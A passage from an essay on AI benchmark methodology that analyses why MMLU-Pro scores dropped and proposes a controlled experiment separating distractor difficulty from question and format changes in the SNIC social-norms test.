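The remaining 12 points can't all be attributed to the tempting wrong answers, because Wang and colleagues also changed the questions. They removed 5,886 as too easy because more than four of eight smaller models had answered them correctly, and added harder problems from university-level science and mathematics. Removing easy questions has the same effect as changing SNIC's mix of norms. If all 5,886 had come from MMLU's 14,042 test questions and GPT-4o had answered every one correctly, its score on the rest would have been 78%, a fall of 9 points, even though the remaining questions were unchanged.

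The builders took precautions that SNIC's builders didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for options wrongly marked as incorrect, and experts reviewed what it found, identifying 2,266 such options across all the sources. The earlier comparison of the two tests showed that many still got through. So even in a test designed to have harder options, the published drop in scores has at least four causes: fewer lucky guesses, harder questions, better distractors and some wrong answer keys.

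A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and change only the answer options. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes a set built this way, MMLU-Robust, which adds plausible wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions in successive rounds. Any change in accuracy between rounds then has to come from the options, though someone still has to check that the added answers are wrong.

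### An experiment that would decide it

The same approach would work for SNIC. The builders would need to keep the norms and the format the same, change the distractors alone, and give both versions to people:

1. Write about six seeds for each of the nine categories, so that every norm counts equally in every comparison.
2. Put every seed into the generated format, with the same two characters and the same style of list. Comparing these scenes with the handwritten originals measures the effect of format.
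3. Make an easy and a hard version of each scene. Both have six objects, three of them mugs, so that guessing among the mugs succeeds a third of the time in either version. In the easy version, the two wrong mugs are full of old coffee. In the hard version, one has a faint stain and the other is clean but belongs to a colleague.
4. Generate ten variants of each version, using the same settings and names for both.
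5. Have people choose one object per scene, with nobody seeing both versions of the same seed. Then ask whether any other object would do just as well.

The builders would then compare the easy and hard versions seed by seed. The table shows how to read the result.

| Models on the hard version | People on the hard version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | About the same | The distractors are harder for these models |
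| Worse | Also worse | The scenes are harder for everyone, or unclear, or have wrong keys |
| About the same | About the same | The new distractors don't add difficulty |
| About the same | Worse | The models follow the builders' rule where people don't |

In the second case, people's answers to the follow-up question would help tell the possibilities apart. If many say that the colleague's mug would be fine, the problem is in the answer key.

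The experiment could use 1,080 scenes instead of 9,000, with ten variants of each of the two versions of 54 seeds. If the effect of the distractors varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to detect a fall of 9 points. If twenty people judged one variant of each version of each seed, the 2,160 judgments would cost $360 at the rate Abrams and colleagues paid for their seed study.
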